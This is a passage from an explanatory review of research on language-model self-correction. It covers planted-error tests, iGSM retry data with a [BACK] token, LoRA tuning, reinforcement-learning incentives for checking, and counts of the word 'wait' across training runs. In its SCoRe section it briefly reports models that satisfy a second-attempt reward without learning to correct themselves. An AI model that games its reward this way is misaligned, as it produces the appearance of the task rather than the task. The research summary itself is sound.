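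Jia and Mu also tested a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, a planted error led it to a wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 41% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. This agrees with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, although the three models differ in more than their training.

### Errors the models made themselves

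Tsui describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice. For a more realistic test, Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

Since the models had left all of these errors uncorrected, Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The true share could be higher, because a model may also fail to use its knowledge when the error is in the user's message. But replying to the user also gives the model a second attempt, and some second attempts succeed by luck. The samples were also small. The 4.3% comes from 138 errors and has a margin of plus or minus 3.4 percentage points.

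Moving the text into the user's turn did not help with roughly nine in ten of these errors. Many of the problems were hard, but when Tsui left out the two most difficult sources in one collection, the figures rose only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The ability explanation may well account for much of the remainder in models of this size, although the same models failed to correct planted errors that they evidently could have corrected.

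Planted errors also tend to differ from the errors models make themselves. Yee and colleagues examined 74 wrong solutions that GPT-4 had produced on its own. Only 7 contained a calculation error that the model had carried through to later steps, the kind these experiments usually imitate. Models that learn to correct planted errors may therefore not learn to correct their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests the two kinds of error separately.

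## Training on text that contains errors and corrections

Tsui's experiments changed only the tuning data, but the data explanation also concerns pretraining, the much larger first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining a large model twice, once with corrections in the text and once without, would be very expensive, and web text is too varied to control. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained small models from scratch on problems generated by a computer program, so they could control every sentence in the training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) published a shorter version under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

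Ye and colleagues began with an error by GPT-4o in a puzzle about nested boxes. The model gave the weight of one box as 2 pounds and left out the box inside it. When they told it that its answer was wrong, it found the omission and solved the puzzle. When they instead asked it to verify the line giving the weight against the problem, sentence by sentence, it quoted the sentence about the inner box and still confirmed the 2 pounds. They suspected that the model hadn't corrected the line straight away because its training data contained too few corrections.

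### Forward chaining with easy arithmetic

Their problems, called iGSM, imitate grade-school word problems. Suppose there are 17 apples and 13 pears, the number of plums equals apples plus pears, and the number of figs is 5 times the number of plums. How many figs are there? The solution defines one quantity per sentence:

```
Define apples as a; so a = 17.
Define pears as p; so p = 13.
Define plums as m; so m = a + p = 17 + 13 = 7.
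Define figs as f; so f = 5 * m = 5 * 7 = 12.
```

The sums look wrong because iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23. This keeps the arithmetic easy, since every number is between 0 and 22. The hard part is ordering the steps, because a model can compute a quantity only after computing everything that quantity depends on. The real problems give the facts out of order and include quantities that the answer doesn't need.

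The most common mistake is a premature step. If a model writes "Define figs as" before it has worked out the plums, it can't delete the words. Ye and colleagues wrote training solutions in which a special token, [BACK], cancels such a step:

```
Define apples as a; so a = 17.
Define figs as [BACK].
Define pears as p; so p = 13.
Define plums as m; so m = a + p = 17 + 13 = 7.
Define figs as f; so f = 5 * m = 5 * 7 = 12.
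```

They call this retry data. The cancelled step stops before it reaches a value, so the text never contains a wrong calculation such as 3 × 12 = 34.

The models used the design of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Some were trained on medium problems of up to 15 operations and tested on problems of up to 23, while others were trained on hard problems of up to 21 operations and tested on problems of up to 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

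### Detecting a mistake without being able to fix it

Ye and colleagues first studied models trained only on correct solutions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to predict right after the words "Define figs as" whether the number of figs could be computed yet. It was right 99% of the time. A second version of the probe was equally accurate after training on only 0.25% as much text as the model, so the information must already have been in the model.

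But when the model had actually made a premature step, the probe flagged it only about 60% of the time. This is consistent with the 99% figure because mistakes are rare and atypical. A model tends to name a quantity too early when its internal state wrongly marks that quantity as ready, and a probe reading that state is most likely to be wrong in the same cases. Ye and colleagues suggest that the signal improves once the model has named the quantity, because the model then focuses on computing it.

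They next used the probe in a method they call "retry upon regret". A program checked the probe after each sentence and, if it indicated a mistake, deleted the sentence and let the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from about 78% to 80%.

The retries must often have gone wrong again, because catching 60% of the mistakes would have cut the failures from 22% to roughly 9% if every retry had succeeded as often as an ordinary step. Even with a perfect detector of premature steps, accuracy reached only 85% with ten retries and 87% with fifty.

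### Pretraining on corrected errors

For the main experiment, Ye and colleagues pretrained new models on retry data. At the start of each solution sentence, their program inserted a premature step and [BACK] with a set probability, and they tried values up to 50%. They trained all models on the same number of tokens. Since corrections take up space, training on retry data covered fewer problems.

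| Method | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on correct solutions | 78% | 84% |
| Same, with retry upon regret | 80% | 86% |
| Same, with a perfect detector and up to 50 retries | 87% | 94% |
| Pretraining on retry data (50% rate) | 94% | 94% |
| Same, with the errors masked | 95% | 96% |

Almost all of the gains came on problems longer than any in training. The model trained only on correct solutions already solved 99% of problems with 15 operations, the maximum for medium problems in the training data.

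Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from trying again at random. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and favours the most probable, also barely helped the models trained on error-free text. Results on the medium problems support their conclusion, because training on retry data helped more than even perfect error detection. On the hard problems the two helped about equally, which suggests that poor detection was the main obstacle there.

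A model trained on many errors can write fewer of them because each correct step is still more probable than each error. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not, and the program inserts an error half of the time. Each ready quantity then has a 25% chance of coming next, and each unready one has a 6.25% chance. A model that writes the most probable continuation will choose a ready quantity. In the experiment, models trained at a 20% error rate used [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and those trained at 50% used it two to four times. Their solutions contained no more unnecessary steps than before.

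The same arithmetic explains why masking is unnecessary. Masking leaves the wrong tokens out of the training objective, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to write them. Across all the tests, accuracy at the 50% rate averaged 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without it.

But the argument holds only if the errors vary. If all the inserted errors at a step were the same tempting mistake, that mistake would have a probability of 50%, twice that of either ready quantity. Many arithmetic errors, such as wrong carries, are of this kind.

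Even uncorrected errors may do limited harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2B on a larger model's worked solutions, after replacing some with completely flawed ones. When a quarter of the solutions were flawed, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, to about the level reached by training on human-written solutions. When all of them were flawed, the drop was 9 points.

It is less certain that the gain from retry data comes from correcting mistakes. Learning where [BACK] belongs also teaches a model which quantities can't be computed yet, which could help it avoid premature steps. The models retried often enough that corrections could account for much of the improvement, but the averages don't show how much each effect contributed. Forbidding [BACK] during the test and measuring how much accuracy fell would separate the two.

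### Adding corrections after pretraining

Adding corrections later, by tuning a finished model, would be much cheaper for developers. Ye and colleagues tried this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small adjustment to some of them. A weight matrix in their model has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and at rank 8 these two matrices contain only 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 trainable numbers.

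The tuning trained few weights, but on medium problems it used as many tokens as pretraining. The table shows accuracy at 23 operations, with errors inserted at a 20% rate.

| Training | Errors not masked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on correct solutions only | 77.7% | n/a |
| Followed by LoRA at rank 4 | 63.3% | 74.3% |
| Followed by LoRA at rank 32 | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Followed by LoRA at rank 256 | 78.8% | 79.1% |
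| Followed by further training of all weights | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| Pretraining on retry data from the start | 91.6% | 87.8% |

At low ranks, LoRA made the model worse, and masking reduced the damage, so masking is useful in light tuning though unnecessary in pretraining. At the highest rank, LoRA helped by about one percentage point. Training all the weights further worked, but it took as much text as the original pretraining, and Ye and colleagues found no significant advantage over using retry data for all of that training.

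Ye and colleagues conjecture that learning to correct mistakes requires large changes to the model's weights, because the model has to revise its internal computation to find an alternative. The placement of the LoRA adjustments may matter too. They applied LoRA to the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and to two of the matrices in each layer. Those two matrices hold only about a sixth of a layer's weights in the GPT-2 design. At rank 256, LoRA could change them substantially, but the rest of the layer stayed fixed.

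### Automatic mistakes and a larger model

Real text has no accompanying program to identify premature steps, so Ye and colleagues tried a cruder method. They took a random later step from the same solution, inserted it early and cancelled it with [BACK]. At a 20% rate, this worked almost as well as training on true errors, with 91.0% accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations.

At a 50% rate, accuracy fell to 61.1%, compared with 93.6% for true errors at the same rate. This is probably because some of the "mistakes" were valid steps that came later in the solution. Cancelling them trains a model to flag correct steps as errors.

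Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, applied the crude recipe to turning questions into SQL database queries. They used OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model pretrained broadly on code. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps for about 9,000 training queries, and a program inserted later steps too early and then cancelled them.

Accuracy was 30.0% before any further training, 54.7% after training on correct steps and 58.7% after training on steps with corrections at a 20% rate. The 4-point gain is smaller than those on iGSM, and the comparison is less strict because each model read its examples five times, so the one trained with corrections saw more text. At a 50% rate, a variant that could insert several errors in a row reached 48.6%, which was worse than error-free training.

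Raczkowska and colleagues also report that the model was less confident just before [BACK] than just after it, and take this as evidence that it had learned to correct itself. But the errors in the training data were random, so a model would be less confident about them whether or not it could detect its own errors.

### Why light tuning works elsewhere

Ye and colleagues strongly advise against using tuning to teach correction. Yet Tsui used LoRA for the successful tuning run on 5,306 examples.

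Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, had similar success with the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They tuned it on 7,000 or 17,000 long solutions written by QwQ. LoRA at rank 64 did about as well as tuning all the weights. With 7,000 examples, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 40.0% with LoRA and to 33.3% with full tuning. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the two tuned results differ by two problems. The tuned model also began to reconsider its steps, using words such as "Alternatively" and "Wait".

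The experiments differ in what the models had read before and in what counted as success:

| Experiment | Earlier training text | Measure | Result of LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | correct iGSM solutions only | fully correct solutions to longer problems | little or no gain |
| Raczkowska and colleagues | mostly code | correct database queries | 50.1% at best, against 54.7% for full training on correct steps |
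| Tsui | broad web text | right answers after a planted error | large gain |
| Li and colleagues | broad web text | answers to hard mathematics and coding problems | large gain |

The training data for the error-free iGSM models contained no corrections, so LoRA had to create the behaviour, including the use of a new token. Web text includes arguments, forum threads and worked solutions in which people change their minds, and models trained on it already use "wait" and "no" to signal such a change. Light tuning may only have to make this existing behaviour more common. This also fits Tsui's finding that inserting a single "Wait" prompted many corrections before any tuning.

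The studies also used different tests. Tsui measured recovery from planted errors, whereas Ye and colleagues had the model solve problems from scratch and catch the mistakes it was prone to make, on problems longer than those it trained on. A model could improve greatly on Tsui's test and hardly at all on Ye and colleagues' test.

LoRA's failure on OpenCoder, which had broad pretraining, seems to contradict this account, but the corrections may not have caused it. Raczkowska and colleagues compared LoRA on retry data with full training on correct data, so both the method and the data differed. At rank 8, LoRA lowered the model's score from 30.0% before tuning to 11.7%, so the method worked poorly on the task itself. A LoRA run on correct steps would be needed to tell whether the corrections were the problem.

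Work on other skills shows that LoRA can succeed or fail in multi-step tasks for reasons unrelated to correction. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) applied LoRA at a single layer of Qwen3-8B, which raised the model's accuracy at following chains of 16 to 24 variable assignments in one pass through the network from about 15% to at least 98%. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), a model tuned with LoRA predicted unseen conversations better than a fully tuned one but followed multi-step procedures less well. A small adjustment seems enough when the network already contains most of what a task needs.

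Li and colleagues also altered the training solutions to find out what the model learned from them. The untuned model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests, and training on about 4,600 correct solutions raised the average to 66.3%.

| Change to the training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solutions that all end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
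| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, only the final write-up kept | 49.5% |

Wrong numbers in the training text did little harm, but disrupting the order of the reasoning removed the whole gain. Training on the final write-ups alone made the model worse than no tuning. In another run, Li and colleagues deleted two thirds of the steps. The model then used checking words like "wait" 45 times as often as the untuned model, but its accuracy was lower, at 53.5%. These scores reflect the whole style of long reasoning, so they don't measure how much of the gain came from catching errors.

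### Planted errors and a model's own errors

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested correction training on four-digit multiplication, using three tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A program replaced some steps in the training solutions with wrong ones, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The wrong steps were masked. A second task used small Sudoku puzzles.

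The experimenters designed the errors to be realistic. Half of the errors in addition steps were close carry errors, like those that large models make in long addition. For at least 95% of the calculation errors that the models made on their own, the program produced the same wrong line at least once in 10,000 tries.

Training on the corrections raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points over training on correct solutions. In Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third did not improve. The models had learned to react to the program's errors much more than to natural ones, which came from copies of the same models trained only on correct solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 announced 94% of the program's errors and 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, it announced 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. After announcing a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong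 step again, and more random sampling made little difference.

A likely reason is that the program put most of its errors where the model would have been right. The model can detect such an error because it conflicts with what the model would have written, but a natural error creates no such conflict. The same problem may explain why Ye and colleagues' probe missed so many actual mistakes.

Retry data may have helped so much in iGSM because a premature step is easy to check. The model only has to see whether the quantities it needs are already in the text, whereas checking a product means recomputing it. The gains in Sudoku, where moves are also easy to check, were larger than in multiplication, which supports this explanation. The amount of training also differed. Ye and colleagues used 100,000 batches of 512 text windows for the medium problems, about 51 million windows in all, while the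 multiplication and Sudoku models trained on 40,000 examples.

Some methods teach a model only to signal that it has gone wrong. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. Half of the 500,000 training examples ended with a wrong step, which was masked, and then a "backtrack" token. These examples didn't show a better step.

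When the 1-billion-parameter model then wrote a single solution without search, it solved 28.9% of the puzzles, compared with 28.6% after training on correct solutions alone. The larger model's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 27.6%. Accuracy rose only when a search program sampled many continuations and used the token to sort them. With 32 samples, the smaller model reached 70.7% without backtracking and 73.5% when the program could return to an earlier step. The token was useful mainly for judging each attempt, and the search program did the retrying.

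Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the correct solutions the search had found. After one round, its ordinary single attempts were almost as accurate as the search. But it had learned from successful paths, so this improvement is better evidence that the model learned to get the answer right the first time than that it learned to check its work unprompted.

### From small models to large ones

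The iGSM experiments show that a model can learn to correct itself unprompted by predicting text, without any reward for right answers. The token counts were equal, so the gain can't come from training on more text. These experiments are the strongest evidence that a model can fail to correct its errors because its training data lacks corrections.

They may not be the cause in large models, which have been trained on some corrections. Whether large models should behave like the error-free iGSM models depends partly on how often web mathematics contains checks. In iGSM, inserting errors at a rate of only 5% raised accuracy on the medium problems with 23 operations from 78% to 84%. But those models were trained only on worked solutions, so even a 5% rate put corrections in much of their text. In a web collection, the same number of corrections would be spread among many other kinds of writing,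 though a larger model might need fewer of them to learn the habit.

The kind of error also limits how far the iGSM result generalizes. In iGSM, [BACK] comes immediately after a premature step. In ordinary arithmetic, a model may have to recompute a value to find the mistake, or may notice it only several lines later, when the result looks impossible. It must then work out which line was wrong and redo everything that depended on it. The iGSM training never required this, so its success doesn't show that a model could learn to do this as easily from text.

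## Reinforcement learning: why some models start to check

The iGSM models learned to correct themselves from text that contained corrections. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Many models start to check their work during such training without being shown how, while others trained with the same rewards hardly check at all. The incentive explanation is meant to account for that difference.

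### What a reward can strengthen

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the method compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless "let me double-check" in a right answer is reinforced as much as a check that caught an error. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

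In training by imitation, by contrast, the model only learns to predict the text of a finished solution. It never has to continue from its own mistake, and it isn't scored on whether it would have reached the right answer, so it gets no credit for recovering from an error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and verification.

Rewards can directly strengthen only what the model writes during training. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing a useful check, a group of four answers will include at least one about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99^4). If the chance is 20%, this rises to about 59%.

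A simplified calculation shows how this affects the speed of learning. Let x be the share of answers that contain a check, A₁ the accuracy of answers with a check and A₀ the accuracy of those without. The average reward is xA₁ + (1 − x)A₀. If training adjusts only the log-odds of checking, the push towards more checking is

```
x(1 − x)(A₁ − A₀)
```

For the same gain in accuracy, the push is about 16 times as strong at x = 0.2 as at x = 0.01. It is zero if the model never checks, or if checking doesn't improve accuracy, either because the checks don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones or because the model already solves every practice problem. If checking lowers accuracy, the push is negative and training removes the checks.

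A rare check may still appear often enough for training to reinforce it. Gandhi and colleagues trained for 250 steps, with four answers to each of 256 puzzles per step, or 256,000 answers. A check with a probability of 0.01 in each answer would appear about 2,500 times in such a run, but one with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear. Networks also generalise, so strengthening one kind of check may make similar ones more likely, including some the model has never written.

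### Two models, one number game

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A right answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy began to climb, eventually reaching about 60%, twice Llama's final accuracy.

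Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' answers: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the much smaller Llama but still seldom backtracked, so size alone doesn't make a model backtrack often.

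Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the difference in learning. To test whether they did, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen habits, tuned Llama on 1,000 of them, and then repeated the training with the same rewards. They call the tuning step priming.

| What Llama read before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
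|---|---|
| nothing extra | about 30% |
| solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | much higher, up to or above Qwen's level |
| wrong solutions with all four behaviours | the same as with right solutions |
| solutions with an empty chain of thought | about 30–35% |
| placeholder text as long as the real solutions | about 30–35% |

The placeholder result shows that longer answers alone didn't help. The wrong solutions worked as well as the right ones, so Llama can't have improved by learning correct answers from Claude. It needed examples of trying something, judging the result and trying again. Priming could also do harm, as when Qwen was trained on solutions with an empty chain of thought and stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

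In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common, but setting subgoals and working backwards less common. When Gandhi and colleagues instead primed a model with only backtracking and either subgoals or working backwards, both behaviours persisted through training.

Countdown suits this kind of learning unusually well. The target is in the question, so checking a result means comparing two numbers, as in "this comes to 1, not 22". A model that never backtracks also gets only one guess. A long chain of additions has no target, and a wrong total looks much like a right one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that rewards can strengthen a model's existing habit of trial and error, but weaker evidence about the habit of redoing arithmetic that looks correct.

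Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) later used the same two models and the same game in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They rewarded only accuracy and format, yet a base model questioned itself and changed its point of view more often as training went on. Models first tuned on solutions written as dialogues improved faster than models tuned on monologues, especially early in training. This supports Gandhi and colleagues' main finding that the style of reasoning a model starts with affects what it gains from rewards.

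### Where the starting habit comes from

If a model must already do some checking before reinforcement learning, it presumably learned to do so from its training text. Gandhi and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to search for verification and backtracking in 200,000 randomly chosen documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. Both behaviors were infrequent even in these collections.

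They then sorted documents by whether they contained the four behaviours and used the Qwen model to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. The resulting enriched and control corpora had 8.3 million tokens each, less than a millionth of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. They trained Llama on one corpus or the other before reinforcement learning. With the enriched corpus, Llama ended up doing about as well as Qwen on Countdown, but with the control corpus it improved little and still behaved like the original Llama.

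The instructions for rewriting the enriched corpus explicitly called for the wanted behaviours, so the Qwen model probably added some checks that weren't in the human-written text. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because the same model rewrote the control text, but the experiment doesn't show how much checking ordinary web text would have to contain.

The data and incentive explanations are compatible. The training text affects how often a model checks its work when reinforcement learning begins, and the rewards can then make checking common or leave it rare.

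Other content in the training text also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the same small Llama model on mathematics problems, and its average score on five tests rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pretraining on FineMath, where Gandhi and colleagues had found few checks, the same kind of training raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. After pretraining on a collection of mathematical questions and answers, it rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. So Llama also lacked mathematical knowledge, or practice in answering questions, and more of either helped it learn from rewards. The amount of mathematics can't explain the advantage of the enriched text in the Countdown experiment, because the control corpus contained the same amount.

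### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment"

The best-known claim that rewards lead models to check their work is about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. DeepSeek trained it directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first tuning it on worked examples. The rewards depended only on whether the answer and format were correct. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through training, the model stopped while solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its steps.

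*DeepSeek-R1* describes a sudden change in how the model reasoned. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. A set of ten reflective words became five to seven times as frequent over the run. *SRPO* (2025) reports a similar trend in another training run, with little sign of checking at first and clear reflection and backtracking later.

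These counts are an imperfect measure of reflection, because the ten words include the ambiguous "but" and "however", and the answers also grew longer. Liu and colleagues compared the two models on 500 competition-style problems and found that R1-Zero's correct answers were eight times as long as the base model's. If the counts are not adjusted for length, reflective words may have been no more frequent per token at the end of training than at the start. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. That change may explain some of the late rise in "wait", but not the occasional uses before it.

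Liu and colleagues also found that the base model already reflected on its work. When they gave DeepSeek-V3-Base the prompt format used to train R1-Zero, some of its answers included remarks like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." To avoid false positives, they counted an answer as reflective only if a keyword search and another language model both detected reflection in it. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not reliably more accurate.

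DeepSeek's account of its pretraining data also suggests that some of this behavior begins before reinforcement learning. The company didn't deliberately include synthetic text, but says that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that self-reflection develops during pretraining and is not unique to reinforcement learning. In *Logic-RL* (2025), a model showed some reflection and verification by training step 10, and words such as "check" and "verify" then gradually became more common.

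At least for R1-Zero, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning strengthened checking the model already did occasionally, rather than creating it. Each training batch held 512 answers, so the model had written about two million by step 4,000. A behaviour that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would have occurred about 200 times by then, but would have been too rare to see on a graph. Even so, turning an occasional remark into a regular habit is a large change, and the rewards did this without anyone writing examples.

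GRPO may have contributed to the longer answers in another way. Liu and colleagues point out that the method usually divides each answer's effect on training by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer. Longer answers are therefore not in themselves a sign of more checking.

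### Tracing the word "wait"

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that covers many training histories instead of one. It counted the word "wait" in the mathematical reasoning of 120 models and training stages, and treated a model as using "wait" if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that used "wait" afterwards |
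|---|---|
| reinforcement learning on a base model that didn't use it | 1 of 18 |
| tuning on reasoning text, from a base model that didn't use it | 13 of 14 |
| reinforcement learning on a model that already used it | 9 of 9 |

OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, hardly used the word after the main part of pretraining. After a later stage that included reasoning text, it used the word about four times per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7.

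The one exception in the first row is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create the habit of checking rather than strengthen an existing one. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the word appeared about once in 3,400 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in the base model, since Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning text and synthetic data, but they can't confirm that this text contained corrections.

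The study measures use of the word "wait", which is only one way to signal a correction. Several of the 18 runs started from Qwen2.5 base models, and Liu and colleagues found that phrases such as "double-check" and "verify again" were most frequent in that family. Kou and colleagues looked for other openings, including "hmm" and "let me check", and found that none replaced "wait". But a model can also check without any such phrase by trying one candidate after another, as Qwen did late in its Countdown training. The study shows that rewards seldom introduce this way of marking a correction, but not how often they introduce correction itself.

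It also reports that accuracy in the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, which suggests that models can gain a lot without "wait". Part of that gain has little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, went from 16.9% to 76.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but Liu and colleagues had reached 69.0% with the same base model and problems by removing the formatting around the question. Much of the model's improvement may therefore have come from learning to cope with the prompt.

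Rewards can also remove a checking habit. Kou and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions full of sentences beginning with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write the word once in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also vanished when they raised the length limit to 8,192 tokens, which suggests that a tight limit penalising long answers was not the cause. Perhaps the model had learned to write the word without learning to check. In the formula above, A₁ would then be no higher than A₀, so the rewards would not reinforce the habit. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, backtracking was useful from the start and the rewards kept it.

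Kou and colleagues also tested whether mistakes made OLMo-3 more likely to write "wait". They had the model continue from solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

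These rates resemble the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f from the earlier calculations, except that writing "wait" doesn't guarantee a correction. The gap between them grew from 27 to 48 percentage points. So in this model, rewards made "wait" more frequent and tied it more closely to actual errors, though they also produced a few more false alarms.

Language models can disagree with human experts when counting checks, which limits how far to trust studies that rely on them. On 60 sentences from OLMo-3, human experts found that the weighted share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training, while one language-model judge reported a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judge agreed with the experts that the share had risen. Gandhi and colleagues relied on such a judge to count behaviours, but not to measure the accuracy gains from priming.

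### Rewarding a better second attempt

With ordinary rewards, a right answer earns 1 point whether the model corrected a mistake along the way or made none. A model can therefore raise its reward by getting more answers right the first time, without learning to correct its mistakes.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this problem in models that make two attempts at each question. Even when the reward depended only on the second attempt, the trained model tended not to change its first answer. Tuning on examples of correction also failed, sometimes because the mistakes in the examples differed from those the trained model made, as with the artificial multiplication errors described earlier. In other cases, the model learned to give its best answer first and then keep it.

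The paper's method, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages and rewards improvement between the first attempt and the second. Suppose a right second answer earns 1 point, with a bonus of 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty of 1 point for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The second attempt then earns 2 points for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −1 for spoiling a right answer. These illustrative values show how a reward can favour correction itself. Since the model always gets a second attempt, SCoRe teaches it to correct itself when given the chance, but doesn't teach it to make that chance unprompted.

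### Rewarding the judgement itself

Another approach is to reward a model for judging its own solutions. In February 2026, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compared this with ordinary training on three Qwen2.5 models. One version of each model received rewards for solving mathematics problems. The other classified its own solutions as right or wrong and received a reward when its verdict matched the answer key. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would earn a reward only half the time. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps.

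The table shows how well the models then judged solutions written by a small model trained on R1's outputs, and how well they solved problems from six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
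| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Rewards for solving problems left the smallest model no better than chance at judging answers, and made the middle one worse at it. This supports the idea that ordinary training neglects checking. A model whose verdicts are unreliable gains little by checking, so rewarding right answers does little to make it check more often or more accurately. Rewarding correct verdicts directly avoids this problem. But in the largest model, training to solve problems improved judging almost as much as training to judge did. The problem may mainly affect small models, though the study didn't test any models larger than these.

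The models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. In at least one case, though, training to solve achieved little, so matching it is less impressive. With a majority vote over several answers, the smallest model solved 52.2% of one set of problems before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

The clearest difference was in solution length. The largest model used 1,152 tokens per problem after training to judge and 4,458 after training to solve. The paper's explanation is that a model that judges better checks its work only where an error seems likely. A simpler possibility is that the solutions were shorter because training to judge never rewarded long ones.

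A test with planted errors bears more directly on unprompted checking. GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the openings of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. The version trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the original model, while the version trained to solve did so only slightly more often. Nobody told the models to look for errors, so a skill learned by judging finished solutions seems to have carried over to unfinished ones. However, the test counted only final answers, so the models may have sometimes reached the right answer without pointing out the mistake.

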